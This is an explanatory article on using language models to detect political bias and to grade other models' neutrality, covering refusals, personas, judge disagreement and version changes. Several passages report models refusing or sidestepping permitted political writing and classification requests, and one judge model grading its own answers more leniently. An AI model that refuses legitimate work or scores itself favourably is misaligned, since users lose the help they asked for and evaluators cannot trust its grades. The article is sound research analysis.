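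But the differences in neutral labels were small. Even Falcon, which often completed the prompts with offensive stereotypes, labeled most of the posts neutral. If strong safeguards were the main cause, Falcon should have labeled far more posts as taking sides.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompt's definition of neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame. By that standard, a report that Hungary refuses to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy is neutral, but the experts called it pro-Russian because it fitted a wider narrative about sanctions. The experts also produced their labels by correcting GPT-3.5's, so the human labels were not independent of the model.

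Researchers have suggested that alignment makes newer models reluctant to flag bias by default. Kennedy and colleagues, for instance, proposed that safety training encourages centrist labels. Under a bare prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled nearly every text "neutral", which fits this explanation, as do GPT-5.4 mini's misses. GPT-5-mini's false alarms do not fit it, and older models such as Zephyr and OLMo 2 could be more reluctant to flag than either GPT model.

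This explanation is an interpretation of the models' outputs, because none of these studies varied alignment alone. Newer models also have different pretraining data and may follow instructions more literally. A model that follows instructions literally might call a sentence neutral just because the prompt didn't define bias.

Researchers could test this by running the same labelled sentences through every version of an open model and comparing d′ and c. OLMo's developers, for example, publish versions from before and after each stage of alignment. The earliest version may not follow instructions reliably, so researchers would need to show every version a few worked examples and compare the probabilities of "biased" and "neutral" as the next word.

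### Political lean in reward models

Alignment could also favour one political side. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models trained on human preferences. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the largest model had the widest gap. The gap was especially wide on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored slightly higher.

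The raters whose preferences trained these models may have leaned left. To reduce the role of opinion, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts and three sizes of model. They first removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the resulting model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The cause remains unknown. Differences in wording between true and false statements might explain the result for one collection, but they did not explain it for the other three.

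These experiments show that reward models can favour left-leaning statements even after training on facts. The reward models scored the statements themselves, so the experiments do not show how a language model would classify someone else's text. Training with such a reward model could make a language model express more left-leaning views without changing which articles it calls biased. Alternatively, it could make the model treat left-leaning articles as more ordinary and flag them less often. Researchers could test this by having a reward model score the answers "biased" and "neutral" for the same article, then repeating the test with the political sides swapped.

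### When a model refuses to judge

Safety training also teaches models to refuse some requests. A refusal to judge a text is neither a flag nor a "neutral" verdict, so how researchers count refusals can change the error rates considerably.

Suppose we ask a model to judge 100 biased and 100 neutral articles. It flags 60 of the biased ones, calls 20 neutral and refuses to judge 20. It flags 10 of the neutral ones, calls 85 neutral and refuses to judge 5.

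| Treatment of refusals | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% (60 of 80) | 10.5% (10 of 95) |
| Count them as "neutral" | 60% (60 of 100) | 10% (10 of 100) |
| Count them as flags | 80% (80 of 100) | 15% (15 of 100) |

How to count refused articles depends on what happens to them. If nobody looks at them again, the model has caught only 60 of the biased articles, and a recall of 75% is misleading. If they go to a human reviewer, it makes more sense to count them as flags. Dropping them measures only how well the model judges the articles it doesn't refuse.

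Refusals can be very common. Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, put 300 political prompts to six models. DeepSeek Chat answered only 12.7% of them, while DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size, answered 99.3%. Chen left refusals and technical errors out of the overall bias scores. DeepSeek Chat scored lower for bias than R1, but possibly because it answered mainly the less sensitive prompts. Chen asked the models questions rather than having them classify texts, so a model that refuses this often might still be willing to judge an article.

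If a model did answer that rarely when judging bias, excluding refusals would make its recall almost meaningless. For example, if it judged 13 of 100 biased articles and flagged 12, its reported recall would be 92%, although it had caught only 12% of the biased articles. Readers couldn't tell from these results how many of the other 87 it would have flagged.

Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, reduced each model's score in proportion to its unusable answers:

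adjusted score = score × (1 − unusable answers / all texts)

Llama 3 gave unusable answers for 679 of 1,580 posts. Anything other than a clear yes or no counted as unusable, so the total includes badly formatted replies as well as refusals. The model's adjusted F1 score was 0.36, which implies about 0.63 on the posts it classified.

This adjustment penalises missing answers but does not show which texts they affect. In the earlier example, where 25 of the 200 verdicts are missing, it lowers recall from 75% to about 66%, but the model flagged only 60% of the biased articles. The adjustment understates the problem because the model refused biased articles four times as often as neutral ones. Reporting separate refusal rates for biased and neutral texts makes this difference visible.

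### How personas change verdicts

Assigning a model a persona in the prompt can also change its verdicts without retraining. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire. Qwen2.5 7B gave different verdicts on 63% of the tweets as an ENFP than as an ESFP, although the two types differ in a single trait. As an ESFP, it favoured "yes, this is hate speech" for every tweet, so it must have flagged only about 37% as an ENFP. Its ENFP verdicts also differed from those of several other types on about 60% of the tweets, whereas its INTJ and ISTJ verdicts differed from each other on 8%.

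The personas did not reliably imitate people. Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 people to judge 20 texts and report their own personality type. People with "feeling" types tended to flag more texts, whereas "thinking" personas increased the models' confidence in a hate-speech verdict.

Political personas had smaller effects. Civelli and colleagues often found differences in flag rates of only a few percentage points. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash identified hate speech more accurately with the persona of someone from the targeted group than with that of an outsider. With outsider personas, it tended to miss implied stereotypes, especially about women and LGBTQ people.

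Other details in a prompt can have similar effects. Masud and colleagues found that telling a model a made-up percentage of people had called a post hateful changed its verdict. Adding user reports to prompts might therefore give a platform better information about what its community finds hateful, but it could also let a coordinated group get harmless posts flagged by filing false reports.

Alignment may limit these effects. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that political personas influenced aligned models less than uncensored ones, but the two groups also differed in other ways. If alignment is the reason, it could make a model's verdicts harder to manipulate, but also harder for a researcher to correct with a prompt.

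## When models grade the neutrality of AI answers

AI companies and researchers also use language models to judge whether other models' answers are politically neutral. These judge models can over-flag or under-flag bias, just like models that check news articles. Their errors are harder to measure, though, because few of the answers they grade have a human label.

Most of these tests use pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take, such as "Argue that the city should hire more police officers" and "Argue that the city should hire fewer police officers". The model under test answers them in separate conversations. A judge model then receives both conversations with a rubric, or set of grading rules, and grades the pair A if the first side got more help, B if the second side did, or C if both got the same. The share of pairs graded C is the model's even-handedness score.

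This method compares the two answers with each other, not with an ideal answer, so a model can pass by refusing both requests or by writing two equally misleading essays. The method also assumes the two requests are equally reasonable. If one asks for a mainstream argument and the other for a fringe one, a model might treat them differently without favouring a party.

### Anthropic's even-handedness test

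Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers using a rubric that covered the evidence and persuasiveness of arguments, the originality of creative writing, and the completeness, clarity and accuracy of explanations. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

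The scores come from the probabilities the judge assigns to its letters, not directly from the letters themselves. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the test, a pair counts as even-handed if the judge assigns a probability of at least 50% to the letter C, so a narrow pass counts as much as a clear one.

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores partly reflect how Anthropic set up the models. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts, which are standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change a model's even-handedness.

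To check the judge, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade each model's answers to a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness grades. But most pairs passed, so the judges would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55. If both judges failed the same number of pairs, these figures imply that each failed about 10 in every 100, and that both failed only about six of the same pairs. The judges therefore agreed on fewer than half of the roughly 14 pairs that at least one of them failed.

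Human raters agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but more consistent grades aren't necessarily more accurate.

The judges differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pair that Claude failed. In the first, one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, and might only say that the issue is complex and that people disagree about it. In the second, one side got a noticeably better argument.

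The judges also had different thresholds for deciding that an answer acknowledged opposing views. To match GPT-5's verdicts as closely as possible, Anthropic had to lower Claude's threshold on this measure from 0.5 to 0.1. The published rates, including 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, use the 0.5 threshold and would probably have been higher if GPT-5 had been the judge.

Anthropic has continued to use the test, and *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also says there that three outside organisations are helping with a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression. Its later report on Claude Sonnet 5 places that model within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Differences this small are hard to interpret, since changing the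 judge could easily produce larger ones.

### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. One charged liberal question describes border enforcement as "racist border militarization", and one charged conservative question claims that the country "is being invaded".

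The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The judge model then gives an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). This method can detect a model that volunteers its opinions to everyone, which a comparison of paired answers might miss. But the judge has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate enough for an answer to include.

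The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wanted did not score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good answer to the same question would score. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested, and OpenAI does not report results from another company's judge.

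Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This could mean that the models agree more readily with liberal users, or that OpenAI's writers made the liberal questions more provocative. The liberal and conservative questions are not word-for-word swaps, so these explanations cannot be separated using the scores alone.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers aren't about politics, so the rate among those that are could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were about politics, for instance, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

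### Three judges, the same answers

The most detailed comparison of judges is in *Clash of Languages*, which used a multilingual version of Anthropic's rubric. The researchers tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For their audit, they had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Cohere's Command A grade one pair of answers from each combination of model, language and topic. All three returned usable grades for 2,419 pairs.

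Gemini graded 85.9% of these pairs as even-handed, and GPT-5.4-mini graded 97.2% as even-handed. Their kappa was only 0.28, mostly because Gemini had a much lower threshold for failing a pair. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini failed about 68 pairs and that Gemini failed about 341, including about 64 of those 68. The two judges therefore largely agreed on the most lopsided pairs.

A majority vote would not have resolved the judges' disagreement. Command A's grades were closer to GPT-5.4-mini's (a kappa of 0.61) than to Gemini's (0.20). Based on these values, a vote among the three would have rated about 97% of the pairs even-handed. That result alone would not show that one judge had failed five times as many pairs as another.

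The researchers chose Gemini as the judge for the main study, and it graded 14.5% of the pairs as failing. Between 60% and 75% of pairs passed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. When Gemini found an imbalance, the side arguing in favour got more help about 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against. The imbalance was in this direction for all 11 models. According to the researchers, neither the direction nor the pattern across topics depended on the judge.

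A separate count of refusals supports the finding about direction. The researchers searched for typical refusal phrases and checked each match by hand. They found 2.86 times as many refusals of requests to argue against a position as of requests to argue for one. Three models produced most of the refusals, but models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three worst topics.

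"In favour" could mean support for gender policies on one topic and for military operations on another, so the direction of the imbalance is not simply left or right. Some of the imbalance may also come from the requests. Two of the five sentence patterns put a word such as "opposing" directly before the topic, which produces requests like "Prepare a report opposing climate change". Many readers would take this as a request to argue for climate action, but the study counts it as a request for the side against. An editorial opposing gender equality policies is also likely to strike many more people as prejudiced than one supporting them, so the two requests are not equivalent. Agreement among judges about the direction of an imbalance can't rule out these causes, because the judges all graded answers to the same requests.

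### Does producing text count as helping?

Most of the disagreement between Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini came from 258 pairs in which Gemini rated the side in favour as getting more help and GPT-5.4-mini rated the two sides as equal. Suppose a user asks for an editorial against a new railway, and the model lists the usual objections but rebuts each one. GPT-5.4-mini tended to count such an answer as help because it contained substantial text, whereas Gemini counted it as a failure to do the task. Anthropic had found the same kind of disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude.

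The researchers checked 12 of these pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the answer to the request to argue against the position changed the subject or gave a balanced overview instead. In others, that answer attributed the requested arguments to distortion or stereotypes, or contained only planning notes. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.4-mini was missing the imbalances the rubric was meant to find.

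This evidence is useful but limited. The 12 pairs came from 12 of the 111 language-topic combinations in which this disagreement occurred, and one was on a topic the researchers later dropped. If the 12 were a random sample, Gemini's reading could be right for anywhere from about 60% to nearly all of the disputed pairs. Even at the low end, GPT-5.4-mini would have missed more than 150 lopsided pairs. But the researchers applied their own reading of the rubric and did not ask independent people to grade the answers. They also checked only pairs the judges disagreed on, so they could not find imbalances that both judges had missed.

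Some of the disagreement comes from the rubric. It lists evidence and persuasiveness as things to consider, but defines the letter C as "the same response type", meaning that the model helped both sides or declined both. A judge that follows this definition literally could reasonably pass two answers of very different quality. Separate questions about whether the model did the task and how well it did it would make such disagreements easier to trace.

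Command A apparently applied another of the rubric's scales in reverse, a five-point scale on which 1 means full compliance and 5 means an unhelpful refusal. Its scores correlated negatively with those of both other judges (−0.35 and −0.49), while those two judges' scores correlated at 0.73 with each other. A researcher using only one judge could easily miss such an error.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

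A judge might favor its own answers. All three judges in *Clash of Languages* were also among the 11 models tested, so the researchers compared each judge's grades for its own answers with the average grades the other two judges gave them.

| Judge | Own pairs | Difference from the other judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 217 | +12.9 points | 9.9 to 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 221 | +0.2 points | −2.0 to 2.7 |
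| Gemini 3 Flash | 222 | −0.5 points | −1.4 to 0.0 |

The 12.9 points probably exaggerate Command A's preference for its own answers, because the comparison does not account for how strict each judge was overall. Gemini passed only 78.0% of Command A's pairs in the main study, which lowers the average that Command A's grades are compared with. A lenient judge with no self-preference would also have been well above that average. Some self-preference still seems likely, because if Gemini's pass rate was about the same in the audit, Command A's pass rate for its own answers must have been at least four points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate for them, although Command A was no more lenient overall.

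The result for Gemini is limited evidence that it doesn't favor its own answers. Gemini passed 99.6% of its own pairs in the main study, but the other judges passed nearly all of them too, so it could hardly have been more lenient than they were. A better test would use answers the judges disagree on and subtract each judge's usual leniency towards other models from its leniency towards itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated two competitors slightly above itself in Anthropic's test, so any bias toward its own answers was too small to put them first. It could still have added a few points to its own score. Companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Fortune noted that Anthropic publicised its scores while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

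### When judges agree but the scale is off-centre

Judges can agree closely and still misplace the political center. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models role-play 20 political situations, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. Three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the answers on ten traits, including egalitarianism and respect for tradition. These ratings produced an overall score from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges' agreement with one another (kappa) ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

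Khetan and Khetan also tested the judges on three control answers. The left-leaning one scored 50.1 on average and the right-leaning one −62.3. The balanced answer should have scored about zero, but it scored 15.5, and the judges' scores for it were very close together. A researcher who looked only at the agreement between judges would have concluded that the scale worked well.

The choice of traits may be the cause. The list seems to count nuanced pragmatism as liberal and moral certainty as conservative. If so, an answer that carefully weighs both sides gets a left-leaning score for being balanced, and replacing the judges would not fix the problem.

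Seven of the eight models had average scores between about 25 and 39, which Khetan and Khetan interpret as a left lean. Measured from the balanced answer's score of 15.5 instead of from zero, the lean would be about 9 to 23 points, but subtracting 15.5 from every score is not a reliable correction. If the whole scale had shifted to the left, the left-leaning control should have been further from zero than the right-leaning one, but it was closer. The right-leaning answer may have been more extreme, and one example of each kind is not enough to tell.

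*Poli-Bias*, which swaps the countries in descriptions of identical military actions, has more thorough checks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of answers for differences in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, for a total from 0 (no difference) to 15. The study tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never graded its own company's answers. The judge also scored each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, in case it favoured whichever came first.

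A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did on the pairs of countries in tension or at war. The gap between the best and worst models was 2.1 points when Claude was the judge, so switching judges shifted scores about as much as switching from the worst model to the best. But the two judges ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93), and their scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

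The researchers then hid the countries' names from the judges to test whether the judges themselves favoured certain countries. Claude's scores hardly changed. Hiding the names lowered its scores for real rivals by only 0.2 points more than for fictional countries, so most of the unevenness in its scores must have come from the answers.

Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. On the half that the researchers had picked at random, the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, and Claude agreed with them at 0.69. On all 50, including pairs chosen because the judges disagreed about them, the kappas were 0.75 and 0.50. Claude was therefore a reasonable substitute for a person on typical pairs but much less reliable on difficult ones. These estimates are rough, though, because only about 25 pairs were picked at random.

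*Poli-Bias* also measured how much answers differ for unimportant reasons. Rewording just the opening sentence of a request changed the answers substantially. Swapping rival countries added another 1.24 points to the difference, and swapping fictional or uncontested countries added 0.57.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for unevenness between rival countries, partly because it often refused to analyse either version of a scenario.

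### Neutral in one language

A model's neutrality can also change with the language of the request. *Clash of Languages* tested this without a judge model. For each topic and language, every model wrote passages supporting a position, passages opposing it and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them.

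Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these positions, and the choice of model for only 12%. The effect of a language depended on the topic, so no language consistently pushed answers towards one side. But systematic differences made up only 12% of all the variation. Most of the rest was among answers to different prompts on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model, so a single answer is weak evidence of a model's usual position.

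Some of the language effect may come from the translated prompts, because every model received the same translations. The classifier also matched human judgement of individual passages only roughly. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.31 to 0.37, while two people's ratings correlated at 0.64. Its averages for whole topics were closer to people's. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that passes a test in English is also neutral in Thai or Swahili.

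### What a neutrality rule would have to specify

These problems matter more when a government makes neutrality a condition of buying AI. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes a US executive order requiring companies that do business with the government to offer chatbots free from political bias. The order, issued in July 2025, required the Office of Management and Budget to tell agencies how to buy models that meet standards of "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality", neither of which is precise enough to determine which models pass.

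If an agency required an even-handedness score of at least 95%, the 2,419 pairs in the *Clash of Languages* audit would together pass with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and fail with Gemini. In the main study, which Gemini graded, only three of the 11 models scored above 95%, and one of them was Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.2%, while larger Claude models scored 94% to 96% in Anthropic's own tests. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, requests, languages and system prompts all differed. But a company that could choose its own test would have an obvious incentive to choose the easier one.

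A workable rule would therefore have to specify the requests, the languages, the rubric, the exact version of the judge and how refusals are treated. It would also need a sample of human-graded answers to show how many imbalances the judge misses and how many it flags wrongly. Requiring a model to do about as well as its competitors under the same judge would be safer than setting an absolute score, because changing the judge affected rankings much less than scores in *Poli-Bias*, but a ranking cannot show whether even the best model is neutral enough.

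Defining neutrality is a harder problem. Axios reports that the order's definition of political bias leans towards the government's own position on contentious issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A model that wrote equally good essays for and against DEI programmes would pass Anthropic's test, but an official applying the order might still object to the essay in favour. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because a moderate opinion is itself a political position. This is a strong objection to claims that a model is absolutely neutral, but a weaker one to paired requests, which test whether a model gives both sides similar help and don't require anyone to decide where the political centre lies.

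Another option is to ask the public. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Hall suggests that companies and policymakers could use such perceptions to evaluate bias. Asking the public avoids the errors of judge models, but people may also see an accurate answer as slanted if it contradicts their beliefs. An agency that used this method would have to decide whose perceptions count and what to do when making an answer seem more neutral also makes it less accurate.

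## Why model updates break comparisons over time

A rule that names an exact judge model soon goes out of date, because companies often retire models little more than a year after releasing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in Anthropic's even-handedness test, lasted 14 months. This turnover also makes it harder to use a model to track bias over several years. If a newspaper's share of flagged articles jumps in the month that the model changes, the newspaper may have become more slanted, or the new version may flag more text.

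### How a model changes under its users

Researchers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a named model and collect replies. Some model names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version, and often include a date, as in claude-3-haiku-20240307. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version. For example, Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

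Users who request a model labeled "latest" can expect it to change, but requests for a specific version can be redirected too. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, only eight weeks after releasing the older model. A script that asked for version 3.7 would have kept running and collected verdicts from version 3.8. On Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Google, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead, which is inconvenient but can't enter a dataset unnoticed.

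Providers can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update meant to improve the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses, released in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. Such an update may have no effect on bias judgements, but users have to test the model to find out.

The instructions given to a model can change too. A company can rewrite its chat app's system prompt at any time. In the Wikipedia experiment by Ahamed and colleagues, a different prompt doubled the number of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged.

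Another change affects temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Researchers often set it to zero to make verdicts more repeatable. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. According to *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that includes the setting. Anyone who repeats an older zero-temperature study on a new Claude model therefore has to use the default temperature.

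Retirement is the most visible change. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models but warns that previews may get only about two weeks. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o. Fine-tuned versions shut down along with their base model, so a researcher who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 to classify bias will lose that classifier when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1.

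Retirement dates also depend on where people use the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while existing Google Cloud customers had until 23 August, according to Google's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before its shutdown in the API. Gemini 2.5 is still running, but Google now limits it to people who have actively used it before, so a newcomer can't check a study that relied on it.

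Academic publishing is slow compared with model updates. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API five weeks before the conference where Ahamed and colleagues published their results.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The first version of the paper had reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, but it had tested only primes. On such a test, a model that switches its default answer from "prime" to "composite" scores near zero, whatever its ability to tell them apart. A bias test that contained only biased sentences would have the same flaw, because a higher threshold for flagging bias would look like a loss of ability.

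### The same sentences, two versions

When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, it recommended Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement. Ahamed and colleagues had tested both, so their data show how the switch would have affected a researcher's results. The table shows what share of the 400 Wikipedia sentences each version flagged.

| Prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
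| Bare | 52.8% | 30.3% | 22.5 points |
| Brief rules | 88.3% | 60.3% | 28.0 points |
| Explained rules | 82.3% | 53.3% | 29.0 points |
| Rules and examples | 67.3% | 58.8% | 8.5 points |

With the brief rules, the false positive rate fell from about 82% to 45%, and recall fell from 94% to 75%. If a tenth of the sentences in a collection were biased, the share flagged would fall from about 84% to 48%. A researcher who didn't know the model had changed might conclude that Wikipedia's editors had removed a lot of biased text.

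Haiku 4.5 is probably the better judge, since its d′ was 0.15 to 0.38 higher under all four prompts. But an improvement breaks comparisons over time just as a decline does, because those comparisons require the error rates to stay the same.

The gap was much smaller when the prompt included examples, possibly because examples show both versions roughly how biased a text must be to get flagged, so the results depend less on each version's default threshold. This is only one experiment with one pair of models, but it suggests that including examples in the prompt may be safer for comparisons over a long period, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

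### A rise that never happened

A change of model version can look like a change in the news. Suppose a model checks 1,000 articles from one newspaper for bias every month, and 200 of each month's articles are biased. The old version has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. In July, the provider replaces it with a version that has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

| | January to June | July to December |
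|---|---|---|
| Biased articles | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 140 | 160 |
| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| Reported flag rate | 22% | 32% |
| Corrected prevalence | 20% | 20% |

The reported flag rate jumps by 10 percentage points, although the newspaper hasn't changed. Most of the increase comes from false alarms, which double.

The last row uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, with each version's own error rates:

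old version: (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 20%

new version: (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 20%

Correcting with out-of-date error rates would increase the error. If the researcher kept using the old version's rates after July, the corrected figure would be (0.32 − 0.10) / 0.60, or about 37%. This would overstate bias in the second half of the year by 17 points, compared with 12 points without the correction.

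A new version can also hide a real change. If the newspaper had cut its share of biased articles from 20% to 5% in July, the new version would have flagged 23% of articles, compared with 22% before the cut.

### Connecting the old version to the new one

The correction only works if the researcher knows both versions' error rates, which means testing both on the same set of human-labelled texts, called an anchor set. The anchor set should have the same kinds of outlet, topic and article as the series.

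The best time to run the old version on the anchor set is at the start of the project. If the researcher stores every verdict with the exact model name, prompt, settings and date, they can still make the comparison after the provider retires the model. Joshi and colleagues had no such record for their debate system.

When a replacement model appears, the researcher runs it on the anchor set too. If the old version still works, both should also judge the same new articles for a month or two. This overlap shows how much of any jump in the results comes from the switch. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to run representative requests on both models before switching.

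The two sets of verdicts are paired, because both versions judged the same texts. McNemar's test is designed for this. It ignores the texts on which the versions agree and asks whether the disagreements run mostly in one direction. If O is the number of texts that only the old version flags and N is the number that only the new version flags, then

χ² = (O − N)² / (O + N)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if a disagreement were equally likely to go either way. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact binomial test is more reliable.

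Suppose the anchor set has 100 biased and 400 neutral articles, and the two versions from the invented series judge all of them.

| | Only the old version flags | Only the new version flags | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased articles | 5 | 15 | 5.0 |
| Neutral articles | 15 | 55 | 22.9 |
| All articles | 20 | 70 | 27.8 |

The new version flags significantly more articles overall, and the separate rows show an increase for both kinds of text. The size of the shift is more useful than the test result. It is 10 percentage points (50 of 500 articles), with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points. The researcher should also report how many verdicts changed in total. If each version flagged 40 articles that the other did not, χ² would be zero even though 80 verdicts had changed, and the series for individual topics could look quite different.

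Ahamed and colleagues did not publish the paired verdicts for the two Haiku models, but their totals set a minimum for χ². With the brief rules, Claude 3 Haiku flagged 353 sentences and Haiku 4.5 flagged 241. Claude 3 Haiku left only 47 unflagged, so Haiku 4.5 can have flagged at most 47 sentences that Claude 3 Haiku did not. Even if it flagged all 47, χ² would be about 61, so chance can't explain the difference.

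A significance test can miss a change in how often a model flags text if it counts only whether each verdict was right. Ahamed and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare prompts, and their figures show that they counted correct verdicts this way. They found no significant differences between Haiku 4.5's prompts. But Haiku 4.5 flagged twice as many sentences with the brief rules as with the bare prompt, and the same test applied to flags gives a χ² of at least 39. Someone who maintains a time series should therefore test for changes in the verdicts themselves.

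The next step is to estimate the new version's recall and false positive rate separately for each important topic, because the switch may affect some topics more than others. Estimates for a single topic are rough, however. If the new version flags 10 of 50 neutral articles about immigration, its true false positive rate on that topic could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

Even the overall correction is imprecise. With 100 biased and 400 neutral articles in the anchor set, errors in the new version's estimated rates alone give the corrected prevalence a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The correction can show that most of a 10-point jump is false, but it can't reliably detect a real change of 2 or 3 points across the switch.

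The cleanest solution is to run the new version on all the old texts, so that one model judges the whole series. This can be expensive, and it is possible only if the researcher kept the texts. A newer model's training data may also include how an old story ended. The model might then treat a confident prediction in a 2024 article as reasonable because it came true, whereas the earlier version could judge only the wording. Comparing the new model's error rates on old and recent anchor texts would help detect this.

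If the researcher cannot relabel the texts, they should mark the break on the chart, show the overlapping months for both versions, and avoid drawing a single line across the break. Statistical agencies do much the same when they change the definition of unemployment.

### When the anchor set goes stale

An anchor set can mislead if its texts or labels end up in a model's training data. BABE and the Wiki Neutrality Corpus are both public, so this could happen to either. The model would then make fewer errors on the anchor set than on articles it has never seen, and the researcher would underestimate its error rates on those articles. The results of Ahamed and colleagues show no sign of wholesale memorisation, since the best model was right on only 69% of the sentences, but a smaller effect is hard to rule out.

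Keeping the labels private and adding newly published articles to the anchor set each year both help. Suppose the old version is right on 80% of the public texts and 78% of the new ones, while its replacement is right on 90% of the public texts and also 78% of the new ones. The replacement does better only on texts that could have been in its training data, which suggests that it has memorised some of the answers.

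New texts are also necessary because the news changes. An anchor set from 2022 has no articles about people, parties and slogans that appeared later, so it can't show how often a model mistakes mentions of them for signs of bias.

Human standards change as well. A description of a social group that most readers accepted ten years ago may sound loaded now, and a slogan that once belonged to one party may have become ordinary English. To measure this change, the researcher can ask today's labellers to judge a random part of the old anchor set without seeing the earlier labels. If the original labellers called 20 of 100 sentences biased and the new group calls 30 of them biased, a model whose verdicts hadn't changed would have different error rates against the new labels.

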